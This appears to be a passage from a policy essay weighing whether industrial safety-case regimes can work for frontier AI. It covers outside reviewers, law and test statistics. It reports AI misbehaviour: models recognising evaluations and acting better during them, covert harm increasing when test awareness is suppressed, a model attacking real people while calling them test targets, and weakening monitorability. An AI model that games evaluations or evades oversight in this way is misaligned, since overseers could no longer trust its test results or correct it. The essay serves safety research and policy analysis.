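The review also gives a reason to be wary of public versions. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader without access to those examples would have overestimated the monitoring, even if everything in the public text was true.

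METR had more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It had a private version of the report and extensive other data. The review covered the danger that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR's opinion on this was particularly useful because Anthropic had updated its threshold for this danger in the August report.

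Anthropic could redact any private information from this review too, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is a sensible compromise because readers learn when something important has been withheld, even if they don't learn what it is.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter article from September, concludes that it is not, partly because METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The article adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

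METR's autumn reviews count somewhat against the worry about bias, since a reviewer biased toward its host would be unlikely to call the host's report far from adequate. They don't address the concern about authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors represent a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for being difficult.

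### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In October, less than two weeks after publishing the training guidelines, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns.

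Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute that account. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they acted within the norms of the time. They feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, and that the company might use the firings as a reason to give outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the firings, but the effect on other staff could matter for the safety cases. An employee who writes a dissenting report about a profitable training run has to believe it is safe to disagree. If the rules for talking to outside evaluators are also unclear, people who know about a weakness may keep quiet.

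On 16 November OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The assessment protocols include a secure on-site workspace, a way of resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Like METR at Anthropic, they can report what they find, but the company decides whether to release a model.

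Critics quickly pointed out that this fell far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

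Von Arx's point about employees is strong because an assessor who can meet only approved staff may never speak to the equivalent of the Nimrod's crews, who could have corrected the aircraft's safety case. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* because the partners were credible and OpenAI had brought them in voluntarily, but thought it failed to meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Three weeks after the announcement, the dispute was about whether OpenAI was keeping even the narrower promise.

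*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety rules, and then write two public reports. OpenAI had promised them access to a selection of models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, as well as training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. Alex Meinke of Apollo later said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and complained that Meinke was trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale thought the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

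If Meinke is right, Apollo would have to limit its published conclusions to the part of a model's training it has evidence about, with perhaps a cautious claim about that model as a whole. It could not draw conclusions about OpenAI's models in general, because a model might learn to deceive at another stage of training, and another model might learn to do so in a different way.

The dispute also shows the disadvantage of reviewing without the power to refuse approval. The FDA can keep a pump off the market until its reviewers have the data they need, whereas Apollo had to negotiate, and when that went badly its head of research complained on social media. Public complaints can put some pressure on a company that wants people to trust it, but only if the press takes notice.

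### What the law requires

A reviewer's power to refuse normally comes from the law. On 18 November the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology published a report on why Britain has no such power over frontier AI. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps. Five of them correspond closely to things that the offshore regime provides:

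| Gap in British law on frontier AI | Offshore counterpart |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | The operator must send its case, with details of the plant, to the regulator |
| No independent verification of safety claims | HSE assesses the operator's reasoning |
| Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company | The operator must comply with its own case while it runs the installation |
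| No requirement for proof of safety before release | Operating without an accepted case is illegal |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | HSE can refuse to accept a case |

The other gaps include missing definitions of acceptable risk, no compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. The weak whistleblower protection would have been relevant to the letter from Korbak and colleagues if they had worked in Britain.

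Britain has AISI, which the committee regards as an internationally recognised centre for testing AI, but AISI is not a regulator and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept, whereas under OpenAI's guidelines the company's managers make that judgement.

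The committee also proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would be closer to the approach of the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act, under which safety cases have become common, than to a detailed code. The committee does not think a duty would be enough by itself, and also wants targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

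Even a complete British law would have less reach than the offshore regime. Oil platforms stand in British waters, while firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could try to keep a model off its own market, but it could not stop a company from training one in California. The committee is also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are hard to control after release. HSE can shut down a platform if its safety case proves wrong, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers.

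Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had found similar weaknesses two months earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law on AI patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, which suggests that the gaps extend beyond catastrophic risks.

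California has gone further than Britain in legislating, but its law focuses on disclosure. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and publish the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. This is a reasonable aim, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But AI companies can release models without California's approval, whereas Waymo needs the state's approval to run driverless cars there.

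### A forecast about the companies

In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecast that companies probably would not produce convincing safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If companies built such AI within four years, he gave them less than a 20% chance of making what he called high-assurance safety cases for it.

His standard is much stricter than anything companies published in 2026. A high-assurance case would be a thorough, auditable argument that the company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime is very low, perhaps under 0.25%. He expected two difficulties in particular. The company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments, which he thought nearly impossible in the time available, and it would have to rule out scheming.

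Greenblatt illustrated the second difficulty with numbers. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence about scheming would turn out to be very favourable. Even if it did, and lowered the probability of scheming to 3%, reaching 0.25% would take a further reduction of about twelve times. Controls such as monitoring might supply part of that, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that they could not provide a tenfold reduction without crippling drawbacks. These are one person's estimates, and a more optimistic starting figure would change the result considerably. METR's verdict on Anthropic nevertheless fits his view fairly well. If the evidence is far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment in models that METR thinks too weak to cause a catastrophe, it will have to improve a lot for stronger ones.

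He also doubted that any company that could not make the safety case would hold back on its own, because it would fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's loosening of its policy supports this view. OpenAI's pause in training is compatible with it, because he expected companies to accept small delays for safety. He also thought that clear evidence of danger could change what some of them did, and the pause came after serious incidents. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's statement, OpenAI has since described the pause as covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models and as putting the company at a competitive disadvantage.

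OpenAI drew much the same lesson about competition. It proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that no company loses ground by being careful. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the threshold would be or how a company would pass, and those details would determine whether the check could stop any developer.

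The forecast is still unresolved because its four-year period runs until early 2029. Progress in 2026 was mostly in letting outsiders read and criticise the companies' arguments. This makes outsiders more likely to notice a bad safety case, but it does not supply the missing evidence for a good one. Greenblatt thought that if a company would go ahead with or without a safety case, it is often better to analyse the risk plainly and to favour tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

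## Which differences are decisive

Security, infusion pumps and automated vehicles all differ from frontier AI, but a difference weakens the argument from precedent only if the earlier fields depended on something that AI lacks. The table compares them on the points that come up most often. Its security column covers carmakers' cybersecurity cases and Britain's scheme for connected products.

| | Security | Infusion pumps | Automated vehicles | Frontier AI |
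|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A named product and stated attackers | A pump with stated users and places of use | Driving within an operational design domain | Almost any use, by almost anyone |
| Hazard list | A threat analysis, revised as attacks change | Four required hazards, plus causes specific to the pump | Long lists of prompts, plus monitoring for surprises | A few catastrophes chosen in advance |
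| Reviewer's power | An authority can refuse a type of car; only the buyer can refuse a connected product | FDA can refuse clearance | California can refuse or restrict a permit; review was mostly voluntary until 2026 | Outside reviewers can criticise but not refuse |
| Adversary | People attacking the product | Mainly faults and mistakes | Mainly faults and surprises on the road | People misusing or stealing the model, and possibly the model itself |
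| Pace of change | Slow for products, fast for attacks | A new submission for each significant change | Software updates to a vehicle with one job | A more capable model every few months |
| Worst-case harm | Depends on the product | A patient's death, repeated if the design is at fault | Deaths in a crash, repeated if the fleet shares a fault | Thousands of deaths or more, perhaps with no recovery |

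Anyone could add more rows. Pumps wear out and models do not, for example, but no safety argument needs a product that wears out. A difference is decisive if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The successful migrations had the feature.
2. Frontier AI lacks it.
3. The safety argument needs it.
4. No adaptation of the method can supply it.

If the earlier fields also lacked a feature that AI lacks, they managed without it, and AI might too. Nobody has shown that safety cases reduced accidents in any of these fields, so "successful" can only mean that a field kept the method and used it for real decisions. It is harder to decide whether the method can be adapted to work without the feature, because researchers may not have found the adaptation yet. The fairest rule is to count only adaptations that somebody can describe using present knowledge. Under this rule, a difference can be decisive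 in 2026 and stop being decisive later. A difference is not decisive merely because companies are reluctant to adapt.

### One harm in one deployment

The earlier safety cases each had a defined scope, but a general-purpose model released to the public does not. A safety argument needs one because hazards depend on a system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby give this dependence as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A frontier model's hazards depend on its surroundings in the same way.

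The best reply is that a developer can narrow the claim to one harm in one deployment. Suppose five hundred named clerks at a hospital use a model to summarise referral letters. The model has no internet access and cannot run code, and a doctor reads the original letter before treating anyone. The developer claims only that the model will not leak patients' records to outsiders. The scope of this claim is as well bounded as a pump's, because an engineer can list the ways a record could leave the system, such as through log files or a clerk's copy, and check each one.

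Narrowing only the harm achieves much less. The claim that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon covers one harm, but if the model is open to the public, the claim must hold for everyone with an internet connection, whatever they already know or own. Most of the 2024 proposals narrowed the claim in this way. Habli and colleagues describe them as arguments about a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment, and call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety of a system with a known purpose.

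Good safety cases for many narrow deployments do not together make a safety case for the model. Suppose 1,000 organisations each show that their own use has at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of an accident somewhere could be as high as 1% per year, and that risk would not appear in any of the 1,000 cases. A flaw in the model could also affect all 1,000 organisations in the same week. Other dangers, such as theft of the model's weights, arise on the developer's own computers, so the developer needs a separate case for those.

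Scope is not a decisive difference, because a developer can limit who uses a model, for what, and with which tools. Many companies won't want to, since much of a general-purpose model's value comes from uses that nobody planned. But a company that wants a single safety case for releasing a very capable model to everybody can't rely on these precedents, because no infusion pump maker ever had to argue that its product was safe for any purpose a buyer might think of.

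### Hazard lists when abilities change

None of the earlier fields could prove its hazard list complete, so completeness doesn't separate them from AI. The FDA asks pump makers to argue that their search for hazards was thorough, and UL 4600 assumes that cars will meet hazards nobody listed. The earlier fields' advantage was that a list stayed useful from one product to the next, because next year's pump can still give an overdose and probably can't do anything its makers have never considered.

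Models gain abilities between versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which people used Anthropic's models on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that work done with Claude Opus 5.5 would take 8.4 working days to reproduce without the model, and that work done with its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, would take 15. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological risk. But he wanted to know what result would have crossed it, and he was not convinced that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

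One reply is to list the hazards in the model's surroundings instead of the model's capabilities. In the hospital, somebody could leak, alter or lose a record, however capable the software is. A more capable model can cause these hazards in new ways but adds few new ones, much as a new keypad adds causes of overdose. The engineer still has to recheck every control. For example, if a clerk checks for leaks by reading the summaries, a better model might be able to hide a patient's details in harmless wording. The engineer would then need a different control, but would know which hazard it was for.

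This works badly for public release because the list of things that could go wrong is open-ended. Buhl and colleagues instead suggest a buffer, an amount of improvement beyond which the developer has to write a new case. A buffer works for steady improvement but not for a jump, and Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

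Developers can at least estimate how much they are missing. Under the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a company has logged 10,000 incidents, and 20 kinds of incident have each happened only once, the next incident has about a one in 500 chance of being a new kind. This could help a robotaxi company decide whether its hazard analysis is nearly finished. An AI company can use the rule too, but a new model may cause different incidents, so the old count is a poor guide to it.

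Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had grown more uncertain after incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests became known. Revising an assessment after incidents is good practice, and the earlier fields did the same after accidents.

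The hazard list is not a decisive difference for a restricted deployment, because an engineer can organise it around a known setting. For an open release, a developer has to know what each new model can do, and learns most of this from tests.

### Missing institutions and missing knowledge

Frontier AI has no outside reviewer who can reject a bad safety case, as HSE could offshore. This weakness is serious but not decisive. Robotaxi companies mostly worked without compulsory review until 2026, and Britain's scheme for connected products still has none. More importantly, governments can create reviewers. Within three years of Lord Cullen's report, offshore operators had a legal duty to submit safety cases. Britain extended safety cases to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, as Habli and colleagues note.

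An AI regulator would have some advantages. Buhl and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could review their safety cases promptly and thoroughly, and the companies could afford the cost. But most of the expertise is inside those companies. A government could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to restrict releases, then add that power if there is evidence of serious risk. This would let officials practise reviewing them, but the power would come too late if the first clear evidence were a catastrophe.

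Voluntary review is less dependable than review by a regulator with a legal right to see each model, because the company can withhold access. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

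Frontier models are released so quickly that any reviewer would struggle to keep up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. Reviewers who had 90 days, as the FDA's did for pumps, would still be reading the first safety case when the second arrived. Development may speed up further. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times faster, and perhaps as much as three times.

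The pace of AI development isn't decisive either. A reviewer can save time by looking only at what has changed, and Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk for Mythos 5.2 already takes this form. Small changes add up, however. If each version were 15% more capable than the last on some measure, capability on that measure would more than double over six versions, although no single review had found much to worry about. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full review. If the review still takes too long, the law can make the company wait. Security engineers also deal with fast change, since attackers improve all the time.

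Money and legislation can provide reviewers and time, but the reviewers could still judge only the evidence that exists. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the lack of capacity to review safety cases from the problem that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems. Even a perfect regulator might have to refuse every highly capable model for lack of a good argument. Refusing them would be a sound use of a safety case regime, but it would not show that anyone can write an adequate case for such a model.

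### Harm too great to learn from

Pump makers and robotaxi companies learn from failures. The FDA drew up its list of pump hazards after thousands of reports, and California restricted Waymo's cars after a few of them drove into closed lanes. Nobody can plan to learn this way from a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish between recoverable harms, where the loss is tolerable, and irreversible ones, such as the loss of secret information. An AI company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it cannot withdraw a model after someone has stolen its weights.

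Frontier AI's worst accidents would be too severe to learn from by trial and error, unlike those of the recent adopters of safety cases. This difference is not decisive, because nuclear plants share it and Britain has required safety cases for them since 1965. Nuclear designers can argue about accidents that have never happened because they understand heat, pressure and radiation well enough to calculate what a reactor will do.

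The size of the harm therefore does not rule out a safety case, but it leaves the developer with no fallback if the case is wrong. A reactor's safety case can draw on physics, and an AI developer needs a substitute. Since nobody understands in detail how a large model works, developers have relied heavily on testing.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials for this chance to fall to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

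n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If a single failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took *p* to be the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by *p* gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death just to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If the company changes its software in the meantime, it also has to argue that the earlier miles still count.

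Car companies can partly get around the rarity of fatal crashes by counting less serious ones, which are much more common. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than human drivers do. A low crash rate is then some evidence of a low death rate, provided the same weaknesses cause both. AI developers can also count lesser failures, such as cheating on a coding task, but nobody knows how closely these track the catastrophic ones.

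A company can run 3 million automated conversations far more easily than a carmaker can drive 275 million miles, but a popular model also gets far more use. If it carries out a billion tasks a year, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a year, which might be acceptable for wrong train times but not for attacks on a power grid. To keep the chance of any such attack below 1% a year, the failure rate per task would have to be below about one in 100 billion. To show this by testing, the company would need 300 billion tests without a failure, equal to 300 years of use.

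The number of tests needed is not a decisive difference, since the earlier fields could not prove safety by counting failure-free tests either. Some critical systems have a target of less than one failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers reach such targets by combining tests with an understanding of the design, such as which parts can fail together. Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests at deployment for much the same reason.

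### Models that recognise tests

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Engineers who drive 275 million miles on dry motorways learn little about snow in a city, but they can test on the roads and in the weather where the cars will operate. A pump on a test bench behaves much as it would beside a patient if the testers match the temperature, pressure and flow.

A product can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and investigators could find the code that engineers had written to produce it. A language model can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, and engineers cannot look up how it will then behave.

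UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on tests that the institute ran on companies' models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on the findings.

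A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and a model that does conclude it may behave no differently. But the safety argument has to allow for the worst case. Suppose testers run 3 million trials without a failure, the model considers that it may be in a test in 96% of them, and it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Dividing 3 by 120,000 gives a failure rate below one in 40,000, which is 25 times weaker than the one in a million that all 3 million trials would have supported. Even that may be too optimistic, because the model might overlook the possibility mainly in dull tasks where it has little opportunity to do harm.

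Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where an unsafe model misbehaves when nobody is checking. A safe model passes a test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model cannot recognise the test and passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 91%. If an unsafe model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51%. Repeating the test helps little, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

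UK AISI tested two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), who leads Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Such a model would therefore look safer in tests than it is.

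An incident during AISI's testing points partly the other way. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise through the software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing that it is in a test may therefore make a model more reckless, or give it an excuse for causing harm.

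Järviniemi's team recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. For example, if a safe model failed the test 1% of the time and an unsafe model that recognised the test failed it 5% of the time, one failure would lower the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 17%. Testing a model that recognises tests can therefore still reveal danger, although it can do little to establish safety.

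Anthropic tried to measure Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested by having an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity go through transcripts of automated audits, which a judge then scored. In 43% of the transcripts, this awareness appeared to have shaped something the model chose to do, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because readers need that information to correct the test results.

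Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

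Developers could watch the model in real use, where the conditions are certain to be realistic. Robotaxi companies already check their predictions this way. For AI, this could work well for common faults, such as cheating on tasks, but a catastrophe would come too soon for the record to help. The approach also depends on monitors that notice misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

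Apollo Research (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals. Researchers find the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model now misbehaves, its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test. If it still behaves well, the result is stronger evidence than an ordinary pass. Apollo reports that evaluators have already used this method on Mythos Preview, and warns that without such access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify strong claims about loss of control.

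This is the best reply, but it is incomplete. Researchers may suppress one sign that a model knows it is being tested and miss another, or disturb the model so much that its behaviour reveals little about normal use. They therefore need to check the method itself. They could train some models to misbehave only outside tests, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask a team that doesn't know which is which to find them. A good success rate would give a safety case something like the calibration record of a measuring instrument. It would still be weaker evidence about a model that had learned to hide its behaviour without being taught to.

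A developer can also combine several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does in its risk report, but a model that can hide its aims could undermine most of that evidence at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

The most dependable way round the problem is to avoid relying on the model's good behaviour. In the hospital example, a computer with no outside connection will not send records over the internet, whatever the model intends. Engineers can establish this from the design and then test the barrier, which, unlike the model, cannot recognise a test and behave better during it. Security engineers do much the same when they restrict untrustworthy people's access to a storeroom. People are also protected, whatever the model intends, if it is not capable enough to cause harm, so long as testers have good reason to think that it isn't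 hiding its skills.

These adaptations cover many uses of AI. Engineers can write a bounded safety case for a model behind a strong barrier, or for one that is plainly too weak to do the harm in question. A human adversary is not a decisive difference, because the security precedent already shows how to describe who might attack or misuse a model and what they can do, though it helps little with the most capable attackers.

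The possibility that the model is an adversary is decisive for one kind of claim, that a highly capable model is safe because it will choose to behave well even where nothing would stop it from misbehaving. This claim is about what the model does when nobody is testing it, so it needs evidence from tests that don't change the model's behaviour. Makers of pumps, cars and secure devices could use such evidence because their products did not adjust to being tested, apart from the Volkswagen cars programmed to detect emissions tests. AI developers are losing this kind of evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Examining the model's internals may eventually replace it, but nobody has yet shown that the method is reliable enough.
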